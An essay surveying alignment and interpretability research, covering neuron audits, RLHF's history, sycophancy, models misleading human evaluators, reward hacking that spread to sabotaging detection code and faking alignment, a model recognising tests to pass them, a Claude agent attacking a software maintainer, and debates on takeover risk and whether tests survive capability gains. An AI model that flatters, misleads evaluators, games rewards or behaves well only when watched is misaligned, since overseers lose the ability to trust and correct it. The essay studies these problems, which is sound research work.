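| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
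|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the companion paper's figure depends partly on which neurons it counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

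Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives tokens that the router has already sorted, so its neurons get less varied input. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

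Despite the post's title, these results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, because they measure how many neurons matter without examining what any of them does. The group's own test of the 90% figure is still to come. But the results do make the practical hope more ambitious than it sounds. At one second per neuron, going through the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take about 79 hours. A verb circuit has only 200 neurons because they only have to explain one choice between two verbs.

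### Which texts the neurons see

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises a different objection, that Goodfire's findings depend on the texts it used, while interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected. The blogger asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post offers no new data, but the concern is older. Shone and Dunlap credit Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) with finding that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset, and they list this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

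Judging a neuron by its output partly solves this problem. The output vector is fixed in the weights, so it doesn't change with the dataset, though the rest of the model may respond to it differently. But a description of when the neuron fires may hold across ten billion ordinary tokens and still fail on a jailbreak that nobody has written yet.

### From neurons to behaviour

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed the older view that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition. Three months later, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a release covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models, so researchers can now at least examine the neurons for themselves.

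Turner and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if every neuron had only one function. Neurons pass information to one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons writing to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Unless most of these neurons duplicate one another, their vectors must overlap. Two neurons can then seem strongly connected in the weights even though they are never active together, so someone reading the weights would see a mechanism that isn't there. Superposition may therefore describe the stream well even if it explains polysemantic neurons poorly.

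A list of readable neurons therefore does not yet explain what a model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group them. The blogger suggests testing whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The Texas circuit passes something like this test, since suppressing the right neurons changed the answer as expected, but its task, recalling a capital, takes only two steps.

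Vectors may also be less simple than their labels suggest. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary neurons may never do the same. But a neuron also contributes a vector that is applied at varying strengths and added to thousands of others, so reading each neuron separately may not be enough to predict what they do together.

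## Human-feedback training as a solution to alignment

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) lets developers change how a model behaves without understanding any of its neurons. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. RLHF helped turn raw language models into usable assistants, and the improvement was so large that some people thought it had solved much of the alignment problem.

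People have made three claims about RLHF that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that it makes models more helpful. Another is that it is a first step researchers need to take before they can work on harder problems, such as supervising systems more capable than themselves. The most ambitious is that it solves alignment, or most of it. Later evidence counts mainly against this last claim, which RLHF's developers had not made.

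### Turning preferences into a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the *reward*. This suits games, which already have a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for cleaning a table well, and a system trained on a rough formula may satisfy it without cleaning the table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed learning the reward from people's choices instead. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better.

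A *reward model* is a network that learns from such choices. For language models, it gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ for the choices that people made. Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of about 0.82 that a person will prefer the first answer. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the person prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70, and training adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely.

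A reward model's scores work like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. The model learns which of two answers people prefer, so a high score does not mean that an answer is true.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. They also found an early case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. When the reward model for the video game Pong learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, it captured only part of the goal. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped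 to prevent this.

### A penalty for drifting

Language models need a further safeguard, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from the version they started with:

$$\text{maximise the average of} \quad r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

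Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, $\pi$ is the probability the new model gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge.

For a single prompt, the best solution has a simple form. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities at a total of one, gives

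$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10%, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Flattery rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 94% with $\beta = 0.2$. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty lets training exploit it much further. A very strong penalty would limit the damage, but it would also keep the model from improving.

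### What InstructGPT achieved

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what its users wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against it, with the drift penalty. They called the result InstructGPT.

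Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and still did so 71% of the time when the researchers added well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so it had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 people who trained it.

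InstructGPT also improved on measures other than human preference. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA. The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, had no advantage without that instruction, and was much more toxic when asked to be toxic. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

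These results strongly support the claim that RLHF makes models more helpful, but they also show how much "helpful" depends on the people giving the feedback. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because the contractors had rewarded modesty. The model could also accept false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, though it added that no scientific evidence supported them.

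### Who claimed that it solved alignment

The 2017 paper called its results a step towards practical applications, and said that if people could communicate their real goals to AI systems, it would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a promising direction, but wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They had aligned a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, and said their approach did not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

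OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published five months later, states even more clearly that the company did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, because the method assumes that people can judge a model's work accurately. The company warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It also planned to train AI systems that help people evaluate other systems and, eventually, AI systems that do alignment research.

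The company thought it could probably build systems aligned well enough to speed up alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, gave his reasons for optimism in December 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He had thought it reasonably likely that the 2017 method wouldn't work. He would have been amazed if InstructGPT had matched the effect of making the model five times larger, but it matched the effect of making it more than a hundred times larger. He warned, however, that the systems of the time were the easy case, and that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

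In July 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence within four years, as Leike explained in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). The company would have had no reason to do this if it thought RLHF had already solved the problem. That year Leike also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". This is the most confident statement from the method's developers, but he was referring to the whole plan, not to RLHF alone.

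Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of the approach would run into trouble. He expected this because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and because a system might behave well until it can do irreversible harm. He had worked on RLHF partly to motivate research on fixes, which seemed pointless to many people while nobody had built the basic version. He still thought the work valuable, but rejected "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" He argued that research on RLHF should have to show that it addresses an important failure.

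The strongest claims came from people discussing the method on forums. They debated *outer alignment*, the problem of finding a training objective that rewards what people really want. (*Inner alignment* is the separate problem of getting the model to pursue that objective rather than something else that scored well in training.) One participant thought that RLHF solved 80% of outer alignment, but admitted that it did not cover tasks too hard for people to judge. Another replied that RLHF was only ordinary reinforcement learning and left open what the people giving feedback should reward.

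A third position was that learned rewards could be optimised further than earlier ones before producing bad results. That would be progress, but a reward that works under today's training may fail under much stronger training. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much optimisation a reward would have to withstand.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an early 2023 post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is the clearest record of someone giving up the strong view. He wrote that RLHF was confusing enough that "even junior alignment researchers like me" had thought it a fairly good solution to outer alignment. He then listed 20 problems, some of which apply to any technique. He also repeated a distinction between using RLHF by itself, as in ChatGPT, and using it as part of a larger plan, and he mostly criticized the first use.

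The claim that RLHF solves alignment therefore came more from people responding to the method than from its inventors. Even among them, the written evidence is limited to a few comments and one admission of having held the view. Many more people may have held it without writing it down, but nobody can tell how many from a handful of posts. Segerie's post does document a revision, since he had held roughly this view and explained why he dropped it, but it would be unfair to describe the case as a laboratory withdrawing its claim.

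### Telling people what they want to hear

In 2023 researchers had much better evidence of the failure OpenAI had warned about. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs instead of true ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, but that alone does not show that the feedback caused the sycophancy.

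The group therefore examined existing data on which answers people prefer. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. When the group optimised answers against a reward model, the answers sometimes became less truthful and more sycophantic.

Together these results link the raters' preferences to the model's behaviour, as in the flattery example but with real data. Even if the reward model scores agreement only slightly higher, and only some of the time, optimisation can amplify that bias. Sharma and colleagues claimed only that human preferences were probably part of the cause, and this caution turned out to be justified.

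Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, from the raw model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released assistant. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

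Developers therefore introduce sycophancy in this sense, but not necessarily through RLHF. Earlier studies had found some sycophancy even in models trained only to predict text. If a model is already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, removing RLHF would not eliminate the sycophancy.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and validated almost anything they wrote, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the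 model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI had described this risk in 2022 and still missed it in its own product. But it noticed the problem quickly and could reverse it, because flattery is fairly easy to recognise in conversations that anyone can read. A wrong answer to a difficult question is much harder to recognise.

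### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about long passages or write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the correct ones.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but not at doing the tasks. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and by 18.3 points for the programs. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, but the training gave wrong answers that looked right as much reward as correct ones.

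The group also tested a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Its correctness increased, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not encourage the model to explain itself well, so evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

This comparison shows why approval is a poor measure of alignment. Only one of the two models improved, and it was not the one that appeared to. The comparison also suggests that the reward is more at fault than reinforcement learning itself. But a perfect reward is available only for tasks with known answers, and RLHF was invented for tasks without them.

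The result also bears on the central argument for OpenAI's plan. Leike had argued that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves because judging work is easier than producing it, as with football matches, smartphones and scientific papers. He noted that work designed to deceive the judge might be an exception and much harder to evaluate. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human judgments can produce similarly misleading work without anyone intending it. More time would probably help the evaluators, as would AI assistance, which Leike's plan included. In one OpenAI experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

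### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Flattery and misleading explanations are bad in themselves, but they don't necessarily make a model dangerous in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that reward hacking could have much wider effects. The researchers used extra training documents or instructions to tell a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

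As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

Automatic tests supplied the reward here, so no human rater was fooled. The researchers later tried to repair the model with standard RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on tasks where it had to act by itself, so someone who had only chatted with it would have thought the repair had worked. This is another failure on out-of-distribution inputs, and it is more worrying than an age probe that fails on Spanish.

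Three remedies did work. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to make the safety training more varied, with situations more like those in which the model misbehaved. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only how to pass these tests, without also learning to be a rule-breaker, as it would if cheating were against its instructions.

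The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks on which cheating was possible, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. Its evidence on RLHF is mixed, because narrow feedback training hid the problem but more varied feedback training helped remove it.

### A criticism that blamed the wrong method

Critics of RLHF also had to correct themselves. In November 2022, a writer known as janus published an influential post about OpenAI's model text-davinci-002, which tended to give nearly the same answer every time to questions with many possible answers, such as a request for a random number. In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF for this loss of variety, called *mode collapse*.

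OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The model had learned to imitate good examples, including earlier outputs that people had rated highly. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, had been optimised against a reward model. Janus added a prominent correction and removed RLHF from the post's title, which became *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The observations about the model's behaviour stood, but they were no longer evidence that RLHF had caused it.

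The measurement was correct, but its interpretation was mistaken, as in several of the errors that favoured new methods. People who were already suspicious of RLHF found the explanation easy to believe. The name contributed to the confusion, because a model that imitates highly rated answers can be described as trained "from human feedback" even without reinforcement learning against a reward model. More of the argument therefore holds as a criticism of human feedback in general than as a criticism of RLHF.

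Reinforcement learning can make a model's output less varied. Segerie retells a story from Christiano about an OpenAI model trained to produce text with positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, because that subject scored as the most positive. The formula for the best solution implies this result when the penalty for drifting from the original model is too weak, since the highest-scoring answer then gets almost all the probability. An automatic measure of sentiment supplied the reward, so the example shows the danger of too much optimisation but is little evidence about human judgement. Christiano also argued that the loss of variety is partly intended, because an assistant that answers factual questions should not produce everything that might appear on the internet.

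The same confusion affected a dispute about whether RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable. One commenter on Christiano's post compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, and that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect. Both sides agreed that RLHF worked to some extent, but disagreed about how much credit or blame it deserved.

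### More obedient than expected

Some pessimism about feedback training also proved wrong. According to Christiano, before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. The 2017 experiments needed feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI needed about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

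InstructGPT also generalised beyond its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet the model could often answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes replied in English. Ouyang and colleagues considered this generalisation important because people cannot supervise a model on every task it will perform.

Despite his long list of problems, Segerie had seen no evidence of ChatGPT resisting correction or shutdown, and he thought people might be able to train models directly not to resist. Christiano similarly thought that theoretical arguments for disaster made it plausible that simple countermeasures would fail to prevent a model from deceiving its trainers, but could not justify being 90% confident of this rather than 50%.

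These are real successes, and they are evidence against the view that language models would ignore or misunderstand simple requests. But the most serious warnings concerned systems that understand what people want and do something else, and a model that follows everyday instructions is only weak evidence about such systems. Leike similarly argued that failing to align today's models would have been a reason to worry more about future ones, but that succeeding does not show that researchers will be able to align future models.

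### Christiano's warning in 2026

By 2026, companies trained their models with many methods besides RLHF, including large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade. This makes it hard to attribute a current model's behavior to human feedback alone. The underlying problem remains because every reward is a stand-in for what the developers want.

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano both spoke about RLHF at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), they described it as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", since training rewards a model for high scores and not for helping people. Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

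He cited a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model could give the answer that people approve of and still act against it. The test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and it doesn't show which part of the training was at fault.

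In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, Christiano told Patel (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%, and considerably higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "they should stop that right now".

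The inventor of RLHF has changed his published views on the method only a little. In 2023 he had already listed its main weaknesses. He had also said that almost all the arguments for disaster apply only once AI systems surpass people, and that nobody knew how far beyond that point the trouble would start. The biggest change is in how soon he expects such systems. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that the technology would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

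According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving one another. OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on a similar hope, and on the assumption that people could tell whether the solution was any good.

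## Whether the field can judge its own progress

OpenAI's plan needed people who could tell a good solution from a bad one. Two months before the company published it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the field lacked this ability. In an essay now available in a later edition as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that AI safety research was making no real progress and "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and he thought more money would produce mostly noise.

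His explanation is partly about incentives: most people in the field, he wrote, choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. The other part is that scientists usually learn which ideas work by trying many that don't, whereas the first serious failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people could build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. As an example of what the textbook might contain, he gave ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers used a more complicated function for decades before they found that ReLU trains deep networks much better. He feared that with alignment, researchers would have to pick the right idea the first time.

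He wrote this before most of the revisions described so far, but they seem to support him. Combined with his essay, they suggest the following argument:

1. Experts took these results for progress.
2. They later lowered their estimate.
3. The errors came to light because somebody had a cheap test.
4. Nobody can safely run such a test on a system more capable than its evaluators.
5. So the field could not recognise a working solution if it had one.

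### Nine revisions

The table lists the evidence for the historical part of the argument. The times are approximate and start from the work that made or inspired each claim.

| Claim | Revision | Who found it | Time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a classifier relied on | Its maps barely change when the network is random | Other researchers | 4 years | Randomise the weights |
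| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | It hardly predicts where edits work | Other researchers | 11 months | Compare tracing and editing fact by fact |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model takes to be true | It finds whatever is most prominent | Other researchers | 1 year | Add an irrelevant word |
| Model editing succeeds 96% of the time | 38.5% in realistic use | Other researchers | 3 years | Let the model answer in its own words |
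| Unlearned models have lost hazardous knowledge | Many of them only hide it | Other researchers | 7 months | Reteach some facts and test the others |
| SAEs will give better detectors of harmful requests | Linear probes did better | A team that had invested in SAEs | 17 months | Train a linear probe |
| SAE probes are a useful addition to the toolkit | They add nothing on average | The same lead researchers | A few months | Choose the probe before seeing the test data |
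| Neurons pack unrelated concepts together | Most seem to have one main job | A co-author of the original work | 6½ years | Retrain the network at several sizes |
| RLHF solves most of outer alignment | It fails where people judge badly | A former believer | Unclear | None at first, only argument |

Experts saw most of these results as progress, but often with more reservations than their readers had. Templeton and colleagues called their safety work very preliminary, and the inventors of RLHF never claimed that it solved alignment. Huben objected to contrast-consistent search in the year it appeared. The field deserves some credit for these reservations, but they don't answer the pessimist, because a developer choosing a safety method may well rely on its reputation and never read the caveats.

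One of the nine estimates also went up: researchers now think better of single neurons than they did in 2020. This case is the most relevant to the argument's conclusion, because failing to recognise a working solution also means underrating something good. In the other eight cases, people thought something worked better than it did. Stricter tests make that mistake less common, but they also make researchers more likely to reject a method that works.

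The neuron case also took the longest to correct. One example proves little, but a plausible reason for the delay is that people keep testing a method while they use it, so one they have given up may go years before anyone tries it again.

Most of the tests in the table took little effort, and several needed only a comparison that the original team could have made before publishing. This is encouraging in one way, because teams can adopt better habits without any new discovery. The neuron audits are an exception, since they relied partly on AI agents that did not exist in 2020.

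RLHF is a different kind of exception, because its critics and OpenAI itself predicted its main weakness before experiments confirmed it. So researchers can sometimes find a flaw in a method by examining its assumptions. Yudkowsky has to accept this too, since his essay consists almost entirely of such predictions.

### What the table leaves out

Nobody has counted how many celebrated alignment and interpretability results held up, as Ioannidis did for medicine. The table would list the same nine revisions whether they came from twelve celebrated results, which would be a terrible record, or from three hundred, which would be a very good one.

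The table also leaves out errors that nobody has been able to test for. A false claim counts as a success until someone exposes it, so the known errors will mostly be ones that a test could expose. This selection supports the pessimist's view, because the cases are evidence of how well researchers correct claims they can check and hardly any evidence about the rest.

Most of the tests also used models whose weights anyone could download, such as GPT-J, Gemma and Llama. Outsiders can't retrain a company's unreleased model or examine its internals. If the same errors occur there, the company's staff or evaluators it gives access to will have to find them.

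In four of the nine cases, the people who corrected the claim had believed it, made it or invested in it. Yudkowsky wrote that in a world that survives, key people look for flaws in their own plans and don't leave this to others. Cammarata, Kantamneni and Engels did this. But a researcher can build a reputation on a well-argued negative result, while a company that finds its newest model unsafe may have to delay a product. Honest corrections by researchers are therefore only modest evidence that companies will correct their own safety claims.

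### How much a passed test is worth

The more often bad methods produce good results, the less a good result should raise confidence in a method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of promising alignment methods work. When teams test their own methods, 90% of those that work pass, but so do 50% of those that don't.

Suppose that 20 of 100 methods work, and that 18 of those pass a test, along with 40 of the 80 that don't work. Then 58 methods pass but only 18 of them work, so a method that passes has only a 31% chance of working. A team that sees its method pass, and knows that nearly all working methods do, can easily forget that 40 methods that don't work passed too.

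Now another group runs an independent test, which 90% of working methods pass but only 10% of failing ones. About 16 working methods and 4 failing ones remain, so the confidence rises to 80%. In terms of odds, each test multiplies the previous figure by the ratio of its two pass rates:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.25 \times 1.8 \times 9 \approx 4$$

Odds of about 4 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of about 80%. The outside test provides much more evidence than the in-house test because methods that don't work pass it less often, while working methods pass both equally often. Comparing results with a null model also screens out methods that don't work, which is the practical case for the dead salmon proposal.

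The multiplication is valid only if the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose that half of the 40 failing methods that passed the first test did so because of a flaw that the second test shares, such as using prompts that the model recognises as tests. Those 20 methods pass again, along with 2 of the other 20, which leaves 22 failing methods among the survivors and lowers the confidence to 42%. If all 40 benefit from the shared flaw, the confidence is 29%. This is slightly lower than before the second test, because that test rejected two good methods and none of the failing ones.

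The starting figure also matters. Someone who thinks only 1% of promising methods work should be just 14% confident after the same two independent passes. Yudkowsky and his critics can therefore disagree about what the same successful experiment shows without either making an arithmetic mistake. More tests would bring their views closer together, but only if the tests are independent and still work on the systems in question.

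Even good tests reject some methods that work. In the example, about 4 of the 20 working methods fail at least one of the two tests. A field that drops every method after one bad result will have fewer false hopes but may also discard methods that work.

### Whether the tests can keep up

Yudkowsky's strongest argument is that such tests may miss problems that don't exist in weaker systems and only appear in more capable ones. For example, a model can only seriously consider overpowering its developers once it has a good chance of succeeding. Researchers can build a toy version of this situation, but he expected that training against it would produce fixes that fail in a much more capable system.

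He also roughly estimated that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after models start behaving well in order to deceive their developers, assuming that this problem is about average in how early it appears. Behavioural tests would be unreliable from that point, because a system that understands what its evaluators are looking for can show it to them.

He allowed that researchers might deliberately produce such problems early. They would then have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. MIRI's version of the essay calls this combination "kinda hard".

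In December 2022 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, debated this question with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour argued that alignment researchers get too little feedback. He said that their main concepts are abstract, and that people are bad at agreeing on such concepts, or breaking them into smaller parts, without many measurements. He therefore expected even large amounts of funding to produce little useful research, because funders can't tell good work from bad.

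Christiano disagreed. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and test their remedies in a way that should carry over. In *deceptive alignment*, a model gets high rewards only so that it can pursue other aims later. If that turned out to be a real problem, he thought researchers would more likely than not be able to study it in the same way.

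He also proposed testing the assumptions behind a method without waiting for the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Some methods require that people can understand a model's internals, and others require that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. Researchers can check both assumptions on today's models. More generally, he advised looking for methods that have no particular reason to fail just as models become dangerous.

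Alfour thought interpretability tools would break at about the time of a catastrophe. Alfour argued that deployed models will have tools and may, for instance, keep notes on the internet, so part of what they know will be outside their weights, where interpretability tools don't look. Christiano asked why the interpretability tools would break then. Alfour replied that their failure would cause the catastrophe.

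They therefore disagree about whether the same change that makes a model dangerous also makes the tests fail, which is a narrower question than whether alignment research gets feedback. If different changes cause these, researchers will probably see a test fail while they can still replace it.

Later evidence partly supports each side. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking is close to what Christiano had predicted, because the researchers deliberately produced the problem and compared remedies on a model that could do little damage.

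But one of the assumptions Christiano wanted to test has since failed, because models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

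This case supports both pessimists and optimists. Greater capability had broken the test, and anyone who looked only at the score would have been reassured, but the company noticed and partly repaired the damage with a fairly simple tool. Nobody knows the true rate. The correction was incomplete, so 8% may be too low, and changing a model's activations can also disturb its behaviour in other ways.

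Yudkowsky had warned that if developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly get fewer bad thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that the detector misses. A tool for reading activations may therefore be a good test only as long as nobody trains a model against it.

Researchers can still safely check many claims about *methods*, even on more capable systems, because most of the tests in the table do not depend on the model behaving well. A copy of a network with its weights randomised is harmless however capable the original was, and if a method finds a "truth direction" in that copy, the method is faulty. Adding the word "Banana" to a prompt is equally safe.

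Researchers can't directly test the claim that a certain model would not seize power if it could, because that would mean giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence from the model's internals, its training, and its behaviour in situations that resemble a real opportunity.

AI models can also help with the evaluation. Christiano described training a single model both to make plans and to judge them, so that the judge improves along with the planner and sees the same data. He asked Alfour why the planner would generalise to dangerous new plans when the judge would not, and did not find the answers convincing. He granted that the scheme could still fail if the judgements were not good enough or the model was only pretending to cooperate. He also worried about remedies that work at the level humans can oversee and fail only beyond it. In July 2026, a Claude agent attacked a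 software project, though it often condemned such attacks when asked, which makes the worry about the planner and the judge more concrete.

### Two laboratories change course

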